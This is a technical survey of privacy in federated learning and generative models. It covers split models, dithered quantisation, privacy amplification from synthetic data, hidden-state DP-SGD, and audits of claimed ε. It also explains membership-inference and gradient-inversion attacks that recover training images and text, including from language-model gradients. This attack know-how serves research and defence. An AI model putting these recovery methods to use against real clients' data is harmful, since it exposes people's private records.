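Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Federated Learning with Enhanced Privacy via Model Splitting and Random Client Participation*, combine a split model with two kinds of random sampling. In each round, every client decides by a private random draw, with probability p, whether to take part. A client that does take part trains on a random fraction q of its records, clips the public part of its model, adds Gaussian noise to that part and sends it. The private part stays on the client. If the noise alone would give one client's message a privacy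 loss of ε₁, the public model's loss for the round is about

ε = ln(1 + p(e^(2qε₁) − 1)).

With ε₁ = 1, q = 0.2 and p = 0.5, this comes to 0.22. Lowering p to 0.1 brings it down to 0.05.

The reduction from p holds only if the server does not know who took part. Li and colleagues assume that the server sees only the combined update and the number of messages, and their paper does not cover the cryptography that would ensure this.

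The reduction from q has a gap because each client carries its private part over from one round to the next. A record in the first round's batch changes the private part, which then affects the second round's public update even if the record is not in the second batch. The proof wrongly assumes that a record outside the batch has no effect. The usual sampling reduction fails for GS-WGAN's discriminators for the same reason. Without the reduction from q, the same formula gives at best 0.62 per round, not 0.22. CENTAUR avoids the problem because its unit of privacy is the whole user, and a user who sits out a round sends nothing.

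Li and colleagues also found that withholding more of the model lowered accuracy. They varied the public part from 10% to 90% of the model, on census records at ε = 2 and handwritten digits at ε = 20. With 90% of the weights private, the clients shared too little to learn from one another. CENTAUR splits the model according to which layers there is reason to expect clients to agree on. A fixed-ratio split has no such basis, and its small reduction in noise does not make up for the lost collaboration.

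A client can also split its update into pieces and send each piece to a different aggregator, so that no aggregator sees the whole update. In *ERIS* (Fenoglio, Polverino and colleagues, 2026), clients do this and then reassemble the averaged pieces with no loss of accuracy. The paper proves an upper bound on the mutual information between a client's data and what one aggregator sees, and the bound is inversely proportional to the number of aggregators. On CIFAR-10, using 50 aggregators reduced the accuracy of a membership attack from 68.5% to 63.0%. Adding noise to each client's update at ε = 10 reduced it almost as much, to 63.4%, but also reduced the model's accuracy from 34.9% to 19.0%.

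Those results are good against that attack, but, as Fenoglio and colleagues say, they are not a differential privacy guarantee. Their limit applies to a client's dataset as a whole and provides no (ε, δ) for individual records. Aggregators who pool their pieces see more, and every client receives the complete averaged model without noise.

### Rounding that counts as noise

Clients often round their updates to save bandwidth. The PS-FedGAN paper counts ordinary rounding as protection, but it gives no differential privacy guarantee because it adds no randomness. *Communication Efficient Private Federated Learning Using Dithering* (Hasırcıoğlu and Gündüz, 2023) describes a randomized form of rounding that does give one.

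They start from subtractive dithering. Suppose the client rounds to whole numbers and wants to send 0.3. The client and the server use a shared seed to draw the same random number u between −0.5 and 0.5. The client sends the rounded value of 0.3 + u, and the server subtracts u from what it receives. If u is 0.4, the client rounds 0.7 to 1 and the server recovers 0.6. If u is −0.1, the client rounds 0.2 to 0 and the server recovers 0.1. Over all values of u, the error is uniformly distributed between −0.5 and 0.5, whatever the input.

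Uniform error still provides poor privacy. If one person's record moves the value from 0.30 to 0.32, the range of possible results shifts from −0.20 to 0.80 to −0.18 to 0.82. A result above 0.80 is possible only with the record, and then occurs 2% of the time, so sharing a single number in a single round already makes δ at least 0.02 for every ε.

Hasırcıoğlu and Gündüz therefore also randomize the grid spacing. For each number, the client and the server draw a value v from a gamma distribution with shape 3/2 and rate 1/2, and set the spacing to 2σ√v. For a given v, the error is uniform between −σ√v and σ√v. To anyone who doesn't know v, the error is a mixture of these uniform distributions, and this choice of gamma distribution makes the mixture exactly Gaussian with standard deviation σ. Each client also clips every example's gradient before rounding. The result is the ordinary Gaussian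 mechanism, and the usual accounting applies.

The method let clients send 5.5 to 12 times fewer bits than they would have with 64-bit numbers, but it did not reduce the noise. At ε = 1.45 on MNIST, it reached 91.39% accuracy, compared with 91.97% when the server added the noise to unrounded updates and 98.90% without privacy protection. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 7.03, the corresponding figures were 51.66%, 50.92% and 80.95%.

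The guarantee protects each client's records from the other clients and from whoever receives the finished model. It does not hold against the server, which knows u and v because it needs them to decode the messages. Hasırcıoğlu and Gündüz suggest running the server's part inside a trusted execution environment if the clients do not trust the server's operator.

### Publishing samples and keeping the generator

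By post-processing, samples from a generator with a privacy guarantee are at least as private as the generator. Somebody who sees ten samples knows less than somebody who has the weights, so a smaller ε may hold for the samples. In *Privacy Amplification Through Synthetic Data*, Pierquin, Bellet and colleagues (2025) worked out when it does for one simple generator, a linear regression model. The data holder fits the model's weights, adds Gaussian noise to them, and produces a synthetic value by multiplying the noisy weights by a list z of d input numbers.

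Hiding the weights adds no privacy if the adversary chooses the generator's input z. Suppose one person's record moves the weights by a distance of 1 in some direction, and the noise in every coordinate has a standard deviation of 1. An adversary who starts with even odds and sees the weights can guess whether the record was present with at best 69% accuracy. An adversary who can only query the model can choose a z of length 1 in the same direction. The output then also moves by 1, with noise of standard deviation 1, so the best accuracy is again 69%. Even a fixed z that nobody chose maliciously leaks as much as the weights for some pair of neighbouring datasets. Pierquin and colleagues prove a similar result for weights trained by noisy gradient descent until they settle. The operator of a web service that lets users choose z therefore cannot claim a smaller ε than the model has.

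If z is secret and its d = 100 entries are drawn from a standard Gaussian, the output is a sum of 100 random products that averages zero whatever the weights are. The person's record no longer shifts the output's average and changes only its spread. If the weights before noise were all zero without the record and had length 1 with it, the record raises the output's variance from 100 to 101. From one sample, the adversary can guess correctly whether the record was used only about 50.1% of the time.

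Measured by Rényi divergence, the privacy loss from releasing one such value is about 1/(2d) of the loss from publishing the weights. For l samples of n numbers each, the fraction is about nl/(2(d − n)). Releasing ten samples of one number each from a model with d = 1,000 would therefore cause about 0.5% of the privacy loss from publishing the weights.

These fractions are exact only for the Gaussian distribution that the outputs approach as d grows. Pierquin and colleagues could not prove the same rate for the outputs themselves. Their numerical estimates suggested that the loss falls roughly in proportion to 1/d for one sample, but only to 1/√d for ten. The analysis also requires d to be at least as large as both n and l, so it does not cover publishing a synthetic dataset of a million rows from a model with a few hundred weights.

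#### Unlimited samples

*Privacy Amplification Persists under Unlimited Synthetic Data Release* (Pierquin, Bellet and colleagues, 2026) proves that even unlimited samples do not fully reveal a linear generator. With unlimited samples, an adversary can work out the spread of the outputs exactly, but for a model with one output, the spread depends only on the length of the weight vector. Random Gaussian inputs have no preferred direction, so rotating the weights changes nothing the adversary can observe. With several outputs, the samples also reveal the angles between the weight vectors, but rotating all the vectors together still has no observable effect.

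In the example with d = 100, the adversary now has to detect a shift of about 1 in a squared length that varies by about 14 from noise alone. Even with infinitely many samples, the adversary's best accuracy is roughly 51%, compared with 69% for an adversary who has the weights.

That example has very short weights, and the gain depends on it. Let R be the greater length of the two neighbouring weight vectors before noise, measured in standard deviations of the noise. When one record changes the weights only slightly, the privacy loss from unlimited samples is at most a fraction

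2R² / (2R² + d − 1)

of the loss from publishing the weights. For d = 100, the fraction is 2% at R = 1, 67% at R = 10 and 99.5% at R = 100. A record that makes very long weights slightly longer is as visible in the length as in the weights themselves, so without a limit on R there is no gain in the worst case. A data holder can impose a limit by shrinking any weight vector that exceeds it.

Under this formula, R² has to be about d/2 to halve the privacy loss. For a model with one output, the noise added to the weights has an average squared length of d, so the noise is then longer than the weights. The reduction is largest when the samples are mostly noise, so a data holder who wants useful samples will usually get little reduction.

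Pierquin and colleagues also give a bound for records that change the weights by a larger amount, but it improves more slowly as d grows. Both bounds apply to linear generators with noise added to the finished weights, not to DP-SGD or neural networks. To see whether the pattern might carry over, they trained variational autoencoders (networks that generate data from random inputs) with DP-SGD and attacked the samples. The attack stopped improving after a certain number of samples, and it did worse against models with more random inputs. The data had only eight possible records, so this is weak evidence about images. For now, a data holder who publishes samples from a GAN should report the ε of the generator.

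### Keeping the intermediate models secret

The standard ε for DP-SGD holds even if every intermediate model is published, but most data holders publish only the last one. For some training problems, keeping the intermediate models secret gives a smaller ε.

In a model with a single weight, each training step might bring any two runs 10% closer together, as happens when the error surface is bowl-shaped. If one record shifts every step by 1, the earlier shifts fade, and the total never exceeds 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which is 10. If the noise added at each step has a standard deviation of 20, the earlier noise fades too, and the total variance approaches 400/(1 − 0.81), or about 2,105. The squared shift divided by the variance is therefore at most 100/2,105, the same as for 19 steps under the standard analysis. With δ = 10⁻⁵, the final weight has an ε of about 1.1 however long the training lasts.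 The standard analysis, which sums over all the steps, gives 36.5 after 10,000 steps.

*Differentially Private Learning Needs Hidden State (Or Much Faster Convergence)* (2022), by Jiayuan Ye and Reza Shokri, proves a bound of this kind for training in small batches when the loss is smooth and strongly convex, meaning that it curves upward by at least a fixed amount everywhere. In the same year, Jason Altschuler and Kunal Talwar proved that the privacy loss also levels off for smooth convex losses without that minimum curvature, as long as the weights stay within a bounded region.

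Linear losses behave differently because the updates do not bring the runs with and without the record closer together. The final model is equivalent to one release with noise of variance Tσ² and a shift equal to the number of batches that included the record. If the record was in all T batches, the squared shift divided by the variance is T²/(Tσ²) = T/σ², the same as the standard sum over steps. Hiding the intermediate models helps only when the batches are random, because it stops the observer from examining the steps one at a time.

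#### A loss function that remembers

Neural networks have non-convex losses, with many valleys, and two runs can drift apart instead of together. Annamalai (2024), in *It's Our Loss*, proved that no general gain is possible there by building a loss function that stores the history of training inside the final weight. The model has one weight, and the gradient does three things at each step:

1. It reads the last digits of the weight, which hold the newest noisy update.
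2. It calculates how strongly that update suggests that the target record was in the batch.
3. It adds the result to a running total in the higher digits, beyond the reach of the noise, and erases the old update.

Clipping would normally remove such a large change to the weight. Annamalai avoids this by using a dataset of ten billion records, each contributing a tiny part of the change. The final weight then contains all the evidence available to an observer of every intermediate model. In 10,000 training runs, half of them with the target record, the measured ε matched the standard bound at ε = 1, 2, 4 and 10.

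Nobody would train a useful model with this loss, and Annamalai leaves open whether secrecy gives ordinary networks some protection. But the usual proof for DP-SGD covers every loss function, and any proof of a smaller ε has to exclude this loss.

*Convergent Privacy Loss of Noisy-SGD without Convexity and Smoothness* (Chien and Li, 2024) proves that the privacy loss of the final model levels off even for non-convex losses if the weights stay within a bounded region and the gradient is Hölder continuous, which means that a small change in the weights can cause only a correspondingly small change in the gradient. Annamalai's gradient breaks this condition because it rounds the weight to separate the digits, and the rounded value jumps as the weight changes. Networks with ReLU units, a very common design, also have gradients that jump. The bound is useful only if it levels off below the standard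 sum for the number of steps taken. Whether it does depends on the size of the region and the smoothness of the gradient.

*Tighter Privacy Auditing of DP-SGD in the Hidden State Threat Model* (2024), by Tudor Cebere, Aurélien Bellet and Nicolas Papernot, finds that batch size matters too. For non-convex losses, hiding the intermediate models gives no privacy gain when batches are large relative to the noise. Smaller batches may allow some gain, but the privacy loss from a record levels off above zero as training continues, whereas with a convex loss it would keep falling towards zero.

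Federated learning cannot use any of these results against the clients, since each of them receives the intermediate models.

### Privacy claims without added noise

Some researchers argue that a system may already contain enough randomness to protect its data. For example, drawing a synthetic sample is random even if training added no noise. Zinan Lin, Vyas Sekar and Giulia Fanti relied on this kind of randomness in the proof for GAN samples described earlier, which covers only small releases. If the extra conditions fail in Pierquin and colleagues' setting, the noise in the weights still guarantees the original ε, but the GAN proof has no such fallback.

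In 2024, Marcel Neunhoeffer and colleagues analysed a much simpler generator, which draws synthetic data from a Gaussian distribution with the same mean and variance as a private list of numbers. Suppose 1,000 people each contribute a number between 0 and 1, and the numbers have a standard deviation of 0.2. Replacing one person's number moves the mean by at most 0.001, which is tiny compared with 0.2, so a single sample reveals almost nothing about that person.

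Now suppose that 999 people contribute 0 and one person contributes 1. Without that person, the mean and variance are both zero, so every sample is exactly 0. With that person, the samples scatter around 0.001, and the probability that a sample is exactly 0 is zero. One sample therefore reveals whether the person took part, so δ is 1. The protection in the first case came from the spread of everyone else's data, but a worst-case guarantee must hold even when there is no such spread.

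A better-known dispute concerns dataset condensation, which replaces a large training set with a small set of synthetic examples chosen so that a model trained on them performs almost as well. Tian Dong, Bo Zhao and Lingjuan Lyu argued in "Privacy for Free" (2022) that condensation also protects the original records. They offered a theoretical analysis and tests in which membership inference attacks did badly. The paper won an outstanding paper award at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference.

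Nicholas Carlini, Vitaly Feldman and Milad Nasr replied the same year that both the theory and the experiments had major flaws. They argued that the results gave no statistically significant evidence that condensation protected privacy better than a naive baseline.

Low average attack accuracy is weak evidence of privacy for any method that publishes a small summary. Suppose a data holder published 500 of its 50,000 records. An attacker who guessed that a record was in the dataset only if it appeared in the release would be right 50.5% of the time in a balanced test, barely better than a coin flip, even though 500 people's records would be public.

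Carlini and colleagues also compared condensation with DP-SGD, the method it was supposed to improve on. Published results for DP-SGD already showed better accuracy and a provably lower limit on the success of membership attacks.

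## What attackers recover from partly shared models

A model released without a differential privacy guarantee can still be hard to attack, so researchers have tested partial sharing directly. They train a model, give an attacker one part of it, and measure what the attacker recovers. Most of these experiments date from 2017 to 2024 and used networks that are small by current standards. Their results help show which parts leak and why, but they are a poor guide to the recovery rates to expect from a model trained today.

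### Ranking records by the discriminator's score

The simplest attack on a GAN needs only the discriminator. In *LOGAN*, Hayes, Melis and colleagues (2017) gave the attacker a pool of candidate records and the number of them, n, that were in the training set. The attacker runs every candidate through the discriminator and names the n with the highest scores as members, without training anything. This works because, after enough passes through the data, the discriminator starts to score the records it trained on higher than other realistic images.

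The table gives the percentage of records named as members that really were members, after at most 400 passes through the data. LFW contains 13,233 photographs of faces. DCGAN is an early convolutional GAN, and BEGAN's discriminator scores an image by how well it can reconstruct that image.

| Training set | Guessing | DCGAN | DCGAN combined with an autoencoder | BEGAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFW, all photographs of ten people | 12 | 98 | 97 | 60 |
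| LFW, a random tenth | 10 | 100 | 100 | 62 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, a random tenth | 10 | 100 | 80 | 19 |

The first row is weaker evidence than it looks because all the training photographs showed the same ten people. A discriminator that had only learned those faces would do well without recognising any single photograph. The random tenths do not have this problem. On a set of retina scans from patients with diabetic eye disease, the attack scored 95%, compared with 20% for guessing.

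BEGAN's 19% shows that the amount of leakage depends on the model's design. Hayes and colleagues attributed this result to less overfitting, since BEGAN's images were still good. They also tried dropout, which switches off random connections during training. Dropout cut the attack's advantage over random guessing from 89 to 70 percentage points for the ten people, and from 52 to 23 points for a training set of 500 people, but it slowed training considerably.

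These GANs trained for fewer updates, relative to the size of their training sets, than those in the original DCGAN and BEGAN papers, so the objection that they trained for too long on too little data is weak. A fairer objection is that the face GAN's pictures were not very good, so nobody would have wanted to publish that model.

The attack matters for PS-FedGAN, whose clients send the server this very network and whose own tests did not include such an attack.

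### Attacking the generator instead

Keeping the discriminator secret makes the attack harder. In a second LOGAN attack, the attacker sees only synthetic samples, trains its own GAN on them, and uses that GAN's discriminator to rank the candidates. Against DCGAN, this attack scored 63% on the ten people, 40% on the random tenth of LFW and 37% on CIFAR-10. On the retina scans it scored 22%, barely above guessing. The attack used 1.6 million samples and took about 42 minutes on one graphics card.

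A scheme such as FedGP shares the generator's weights, which puts it between these two cases. *GAN-Leaks* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack for this situation. For each candidate record x, the attacker searches for the input z whose output G(z) is closest to x. A generator should reproduce a record it trained on more exactly than a new one, so a small distance between G(z) and x suggests that x was in the training data.

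Some images, such as a face against a plain background, are easy for any generator to reproduce. The attacker therefore trains a reference generator on other data, measures the distance from x to its closest output, and subtracts that from the distance for the target generator. If x is 0.10 from the target generator's closest output and 0.25 from the reference generator's, the difference of −0.15 suggests that x was in the target's training data. If both distances are 0.10, the difference is 0, which suggests that x is simply easy to reproduce.

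Chen, Yu and colleagues tested four GAN designs on 20,000 photographs of celebrities. They measured success by AUC, the probability that the attack ranks a random member above a random non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| What the attacker has | PGGAN | WGAN-GP | DCGAN | VAEGAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samples only | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| Samples for inputs z of its choice | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
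| The generator's weights | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.76 |
| The discriminator (LOGAN's attack) | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.61 |

For three of the four designs, the discriminator leaked far more than the generator. VAEGAN is the exception because its training also rewards the generator for reconstructing the real records, so withholding its discriminator would still release the part that leaks more. The gap was even wider for a WGAN-GP trained on the records of 8,192 intensive-care patients, where the attack on the discriminator had an AUC of 0.98, compared with 0.59 for the generator's weights and 0.56 for samples.

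Chen, Yu and colleagues called access to the discriminator unrealistic because developers normally throw it away after training. That assumption was reasonable for published image generators, but it does not hold for federated schemes in which participants share the discriminator.

The generator's advantage depends on a large training set. With 512 faces or fewer, attacks using only samples reached an AUC of 0.97 or more for both designs tested. The AUCs fell to 0.79 and 0.72 at 2,048 faces, and to 0.51 for both at 20,000. A client with a few hundred records is in the range where these attacks worked best, and FedGP's smallest clients held about 500 images each. However, the figures do not carry over directly, because FedGP's server averages many clients' generators.

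### A GAN trained to resist the attack

*PrivGAN* (Mukherjee, Xu and colleagues, 2020) aims to prevent memorisation without adding noise. It splits the training data into parts and trains a separate generator and discriminator on each. Training penalises the generators when an extra network correctly identifies which of them made a synthetic image. A generator that reproduced records from its own part would be easy to identify, so the penalty pushes all the generators toward what the parts have in common. A weight λ sets the strength of the penalty.

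The defence appears very effective against LOGAN's ranking attack. At λ = 10, the attack's accuracy fell from 47% to 10% on handwritten digits, from 53% to 10% on clothing, from 72% to 9% on faces and from 72% to 15% on CIFAR-10. Random guessing gives 10%. As λ rose, image quality declined and some classes became overrepresented.

Mukherjee and colleagues then asked how well any attacker who sees only the discriminator's scores could do. They measured the total variation distance between the score distributions of members and non-members, which is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. In a test with equal numbers of members and non-members, the best possible accuracy is (1 + distance) / 2.

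On CIFAR-10 the distance fell from 0.91 to 0.24, which still allows an accuracy of 62%. On faces, when λ rose from 1 to 10, the ranking attack's accuracy fell from 10.7% to 8.6%, while the distance rose from 0.10 to 0.26. The scores of members and non-members had moved further apart, but the attack could not use the difference because it assumes that members score higher. Part of the rise in distance may be sampling noise, because the estimate sorts the scores of a fairly small group of photographs into bins. Even so, the scores clearly held some information about membership while the attack performed at chance level.

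Mukherjee and colleagues say that privGAN does not provide the kind of guarantee that differential privacy does. They also advise against publishing the extra network, since an attacker could use it to work out which part of the data a sample came from.

### A music model that resisted

In the most recent test of a discriminator, the attack did barely better than guessing. Chow, Samiullah and colleagues, in *Assessing the Effectiveness of Membership Inference on Generative Music* (December 2025), ran the LOGAN attack on MuseGAN, a GAN that writes short pieces for five instruments. On a copy trained on half of a collection of about 21,000 pieces, the attack was right 50.4% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. They trained a second copy on a tenth of the collection for ten times as many rounds, to make it overfit, and the attack averaged 11%, compared with 10% for guessing.

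At its best checkpoint, the attack on the second copy reached 13.4%, or about 354 members found among 2,639. Guessing would find 266, and the difference is too large to be luck. The signal was still faint, far below what LOGAN found with faces. An attack on MuseGAN's samples that compared pieces note by note did no better than chance.

Chow and colleagues call the study preliminary. They had little computing power, tested one design, and suspect that their distance measure does not suit music, because two versions of a tune in different keys share few notes. They also did not adjust the scores for how easy each piece is to reproduce, an adjustment that helped considerably in GAN-Leaks. The study is decent evidence that a discriminator need not memorise its training data, but it does not show that models trained on music are safe.

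### Sharing a fraction of the gradients

In 2015, Reza Shokri and Vitaly Shmatikov proposed an early form of federated learning in *Privacy-Preserving Deep Learning*. Each participant trains on its own data, uploads only a chosen fraction of its gradient entries (the largest tenth, for example) and downloads the others' changes. Accuracy stayed close to that of ordinary training on pooled data.

Shokri and Shmatikov also described a version with noise, but they stated ε for each uploaded parameter, which makes the privacy loss look small. If a client uploads 10,000 parameters at ε = 0.1 each, simple composition gives a total ε of 1,000 for a single round. Abadi and colleagues, who introduced DP-SGD the following year, put each participant's total privacy loss in Shokri and Shmatikov's experiment on handwritten digits at more than several thousand. In DP-SGD, one ε covers the whole gradient.

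Hitaj, Ateniese and Pérez-Cruz (2017), in *Deep Models Under the GAN*, attacked this scheme as an ordinary participant. If only the victim has pictures of class A, the attacker uses the shared classifier as the discriminator of a GAN and trains a generator to make images that the classifier labels as A. The attacker then adds these images to the joint training under a false label, B. The victim's next updates have to separate A from B more sharply, which gives the generator more detail to copy.

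The generator produces typical members of a class, not particular training records. This is harmless for handwritten digits, since everyone knows what a 3 looks like, but it is a serious breach when a class is one person's face. The tests used digits and a set of only 400 grey-scale face photographs. Zhu, Liu and Han (2019) noted in *Deep Leakage from Gradients* that such attacks work only when all members of a class look alike.

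Hitaj and colleagues also argued that differential privacy for single records would not stop their attack. They are right, because a guarantee for each photograph does little to protect a person who appears in fifty of them. A guarantee for each participant would rule the attack out.

### Getting a layer's input back by division

Some parts of a gradient reveal the training record almost directly. For each unit j, a fully connected layer computes y_j = W_j · a + b_j, where a is the layer's input vector, W_j the unit's weights and b_j its bias. If d_j is the rate at which the loss changes with y_j, then by the chain rule the bias gradient is d_j and the weight gradient is d_j · a. Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient gives a.

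For example, if the input is (0.2, 0.7, 0.5) and d_j is −0.4, the client sends a weight gradient of (−0.08, −0.28, −0.20) and a bias gradient of −0.4. Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient returns (0.2, 0.7, 0.5) exactly. If this is the network's first layer, the recovered numbers are the record itself. If it is a later layer, they are the features that the earlier layers computed from the record.

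When a gradient is computed on a single image, an attacker can recover the image from one unit in a fully connected first layer by dividing the unit's weight gradients by its bias gradient, provided the bias gradient is not zero. For a 28-by-28 image, this takes 785 numbers, less than 0.1% of the gradient of a network with a million weights. Clipping without noise does not prevent this, because it multiplies every entry by the same factor, which cancels in the division.

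Random gaps in the gradient may not help. Suppose a client trains on one image and uploads a random 10% of the entries for a first layer with 1,000 units. The attacker can recover a given pixel through any unit for which the client happened to upload both the bias entry and the weight entry for that pixel. That is 1% of the units, or about ten of them, so nearly every pixel comes through. (A scheme that picks the largest entries would leave a different pattern of gaps.)

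Batching makes recovery harder. With two records in the batch, the client sends the sum of their gradients, and the division returns a weighted average of the two records. If the second record is (1, 0, 0) with d_j = −0.1, the attacker gets (0.36, 0.56, 0.40), which is 80% of the first record and 20% of the second. The attacker can still recover a record exactly from a unit that responds to no other record in the batch, because the others contribute zero to that unit's gradient.

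The last layer, which FedCG's clients share, reveals labels in a similar way. In a classifier trained with the usual loss, d_j is the predicted probability of class j, minus 1 if j is the true class. With predictions of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and a true label of 2, the three values are 0.7, −0.8 and 0.1. Only the value for the true class is negative. *Privacy Attack in Federated Learning is Not Easy* (Zhu, Huang and Xie, 2024) describes how later researchers extended this from finding one record's label to estimating how many records of each class a batch contains.

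### Matching the gradient

Where division does not work, an attacker can search for the private data with gradient matching, the attack that Wu and colleagues ran against FedCG. Zhu, Liu and Han, who introduced it, search for the image and its label together. Their attack recovered photographs almost pixel for pixel, and whole sentences from BERT, a language model. It worked for batches of up to eight and images of up to 64 by 64 pixels. The test conditions favored the attacker because the networks had random, untrained weights and the researchers had replaced the usual ReLU units with smoother ones.

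The best defence Zhu, Liu and Han found was to share only part of the gradient. When they set more than about 20% of its entries to zero, starting with the smallest, the recovered images were no longer recognisable. They concluded that pruning the gradient was a practical way to prevent the leak, since other researchers had trained models with over 99% of the entries removed.

The test does not fully support this conclusion. The attack tried to match every gradient entry, including those that pruning had set to zero, but an attacker can see which entries are zero and leave them out of the comparison. A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, and 1% of a million gradient entries is 10,000, so the attacker would still have more known values than unknowns. That does not prove that the search would succeed, but the pruning experiment did not test it.

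#### Text, single layers and adapters

Text proved easier to recover than images. *DAGER* (2024) recovers whole batches of text exactly from the gradients of only the first two attention layers of a language model. It extends the division argument. The weight gradient of a layer is a sum of one term per token (a word or piece of a word), so each of its rows is a combination of the tokens' input vectors. If the batch has fewer tokens than the vectors have coordinates, the rows span only part of the space. Since the vocabulary is finite, the attacker can test whether each token's vector lies in that part, which is true of the tokens in the batch and almost certainly false of any other.

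Models that write text from left to right are the most exposed, because the attacker can rebuild a sentence one token at a time. Larger models leak more, because the attack gets stronger as the vectors get longer. According to *DAGER*, receiving undefended gradients from such models is essentially the same as receiving the data.

Weijun Li, Qiongkai Xu and Mark Dras tested partial sharing in *Seeing the Forest through the Trees* (2024). They found that an attacker could recover training text from the gradients of a single transformer layer, and even from those of one linear component with 0.54% of the model's parameters.

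Many federated projects now freeze a large pretrained model and have each client train and share only an adapter, a small module added between the existing layers. Hasin Us Sami and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient Inversion Attacks on Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, reconstructed large batches of clients' images from adapter gradients alone. In their attack, a dishonest server had designed the pretrained model and the adapter for this purpose. The result therefore applies to clients who accept a model from an untrusted server. It does not show that an ordinary adapter leaks as much to a server that only observes the gradients it receives.

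### Tests in which partial sharing held up

Some experiments favour partial sharing. In *Privacy Assessment of Federated Learning using Private Personalized Layers*, Jourdan, Boutet and Frindel (2021) trained a network to recognise activities such as walking and jogging from phone motion sensors. Clients shared the early convolutional layers and kept the later ones private. The server, acting as the attacker, trained a classifier on the clients' updates to tell who had taken part in the earlier joint training. On a dataset of 24 people, its accuracy was close to the 50% expected from guessing. Activity recognition also improved slightly, because each person had their own final layers.

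The same shared layers still revealed other information. When clients shared the whole model, the server could infer a person's gender from an update about 90% of the time. Keeping the last layers private reduced the accuracy of such inferences by 10% to 20%, leaving it far above the 50% expected from guessing. With 24 people, the attacker had very few examples of what a participant's update looks like, so a near-chance result could mean either that the layers reveal little or that the attacker had too little data to learn from.

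Jourdan and colleagues found that private layers protected people better than adding noise to the updates, and reduced accuracy less. They used a single noise level and reported no ε, so the comparison is with one arbitrary setting.

Zhu, Huang and Xie raised a broader challenge in a 2024 study. They ran nine published attacks, eight by the server and one by a client, in a realistic federated system without any defence, and none could effectively recover clients' data. Many of the attacks rebuilt good images from the gradient of a single record, or of a few records averaged together. They failed when each client trained on many batches before reporting, as clients normally do, because the server then sees only the total change in the weights. The best of the nine, Robbing the Fed, inserts two extra layers in front of the model, and these seriously harm its training.

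This is good evidence that published demonstrations overstate the danger to ordinary federated learning. It is less reassuring for the GAN schemes, because PS-FedGAN's client reports after every step and UFed-GAN's client sends the gradient of one batch, and both practices remove the obstacle that defeated the attacks.

### Why a failed attack sets no limit

Because ε limits how well membership inference can work, a successful attack gives a lower bound on ε. If an attack identifies 5% of members while wrongly flagging 0.1% of non-members, then ε must be at least ln 50, or about 3.9, leaving aside δ and sampling error. If it identifies only 0.1% of members while wrongly flagging the same share of non-members, the lower bound is 0, which holds for every procedure, including one that publishes the raw data.

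A successful attack proves that a model leaks, but an attack can fail either because the model doesn't leak or because the attack is weak. In GAN-Leaks, the AUC of an attack on VAEGAN's weights rose from 0.63 to 0.76 on the same model after the researchers subtracted the reference generator's distance.

In *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) re-tested five defences that have no privacy proof, using CIFAR-10, and found that the original evaluations had underestimated the leak by about a factor of ten. They attribute this to three habits in how researchers test such defences.

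Some evaluations average an attack's success over the whole dataset, which can hide a complete loss of privacy for one person. Aerni and colleagues illustrate this with a mock defence that outputs 1 if a certain person's record is in the training data and 0 otherwise. Over a dataset of 50,000 records, the best attack identifies records that were in the training data at a rate at most 0.002 percentage points above its false alarm rate, so the defence passes. Adding more people to the dataset improves the score without protecting the exposed person. Aerni and colleagues propose measuring the leak for the most vulnerable records instead. To save computing time, they plant canaries, which are artificial records that mimic the most vulnerable ones.

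Another mistake is using a weak attack, or one that ignores how the defence works. Aerni and colleagues started with LiRA, a strong membership attack, and adapted it to each defence. In LiRA, the attacker trains many models, some with the target record and some without, and notes the score that each gives the record. The attacker then fits a bell curve to each group's scores and checks which curve better explains the score from the real model. The pruning test and the ranking attack on privGAN both fall short of the standard set by these adapted attacks.

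The third is comparing the defence with a poor version of DP-SGD. None of the five original evaluations included a DP-SGD model with more than 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The privGAN paper has a similar weakness. It reports better images than DPGAN at a comparable level of resistance to attack, but it was published before Bie and colleagues showed how much DPGAN gains from extra discriminator steps.

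None of the five defences shared part of a GAN or withheld layers, so the factor of ten does not transfer to those schemes. However, like the evaluations of those defences, LOGAN, GAN-Leaks, the music study and the study of personal layers all report attack success over a whole group of records or people.

Aerni and colleagues also trained a model using DP-SGD with so little noise that its ε gave no meaningful privacy guarantee. They tuned it to at least 88% accuracy, similar to the five defences, and it withstood their attacks better than any of those defences did. A data holder who cannot add enough noise for a useful guarantee may therefore still do better with clipping and a little noise than with an untested scheme for withholding parts of the model.

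## Audits of models and code that claim differential privacy

A data holder can add noise and still release a model without the guarantee they claim. The privacy proof covers an algorithm, but the program that implements it may skip a step, miscount the privacy loss, or draw its batches in a way the proof does not cover. Auditors attack the program's output and compare the result with the claimed ε.

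### From error rates to a lower bound on ε

An auditor picks a target record and builds two neighbouring datasets, one with the record and one without it. The audit then has four steps:

1. Train the model many times on each dataset.
2. Run a membership test on each trained model to guess whether the target record was in its data.
3. Calculate the true positive rate (TPR), which is the share of runs with the record that the test flags, and the false positive rate (FPR), the share of runs without the record that it flags.
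4. Convert the two rates into a lower bound on ε.

The set of outputs that the test flags is one of the sets S in the definition of differential privacy. Its probability is TPR with the record and FPR without it, so the definition requires TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ. Rearranging gives

ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ)/FPR).

If the test flags 50% of the runs with the record and 1% of the runs without it, and δ is negligible, then ε is at least ln 50, or about 3.9, so a claim of ε = 1 would be false.

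The same argument applies to outputs the test does not flag, which gives ε ≥ ln((1 − FPR − δ)/(1 − TPR)). A test with a TPR of 99% and an FPR of 50% gives a bound of 0.7 by the first formula but 3.9 by the second, so auditors calculate both and report the larger.

The measured rates come from a limited number of runs, so auditors replace them with the least favourable values in a confidence interval, usually at 95%. With 1,000 runs on each dataset, 500 true positives and 10 false positives are compatible with a TPR of 46.9% and an FPR of 1.8%, which lowers the bound from 3.9 to 3.2. With 100 runs on each dataset, the same measured rates of 50% and 1% give a bound of only 2.0.

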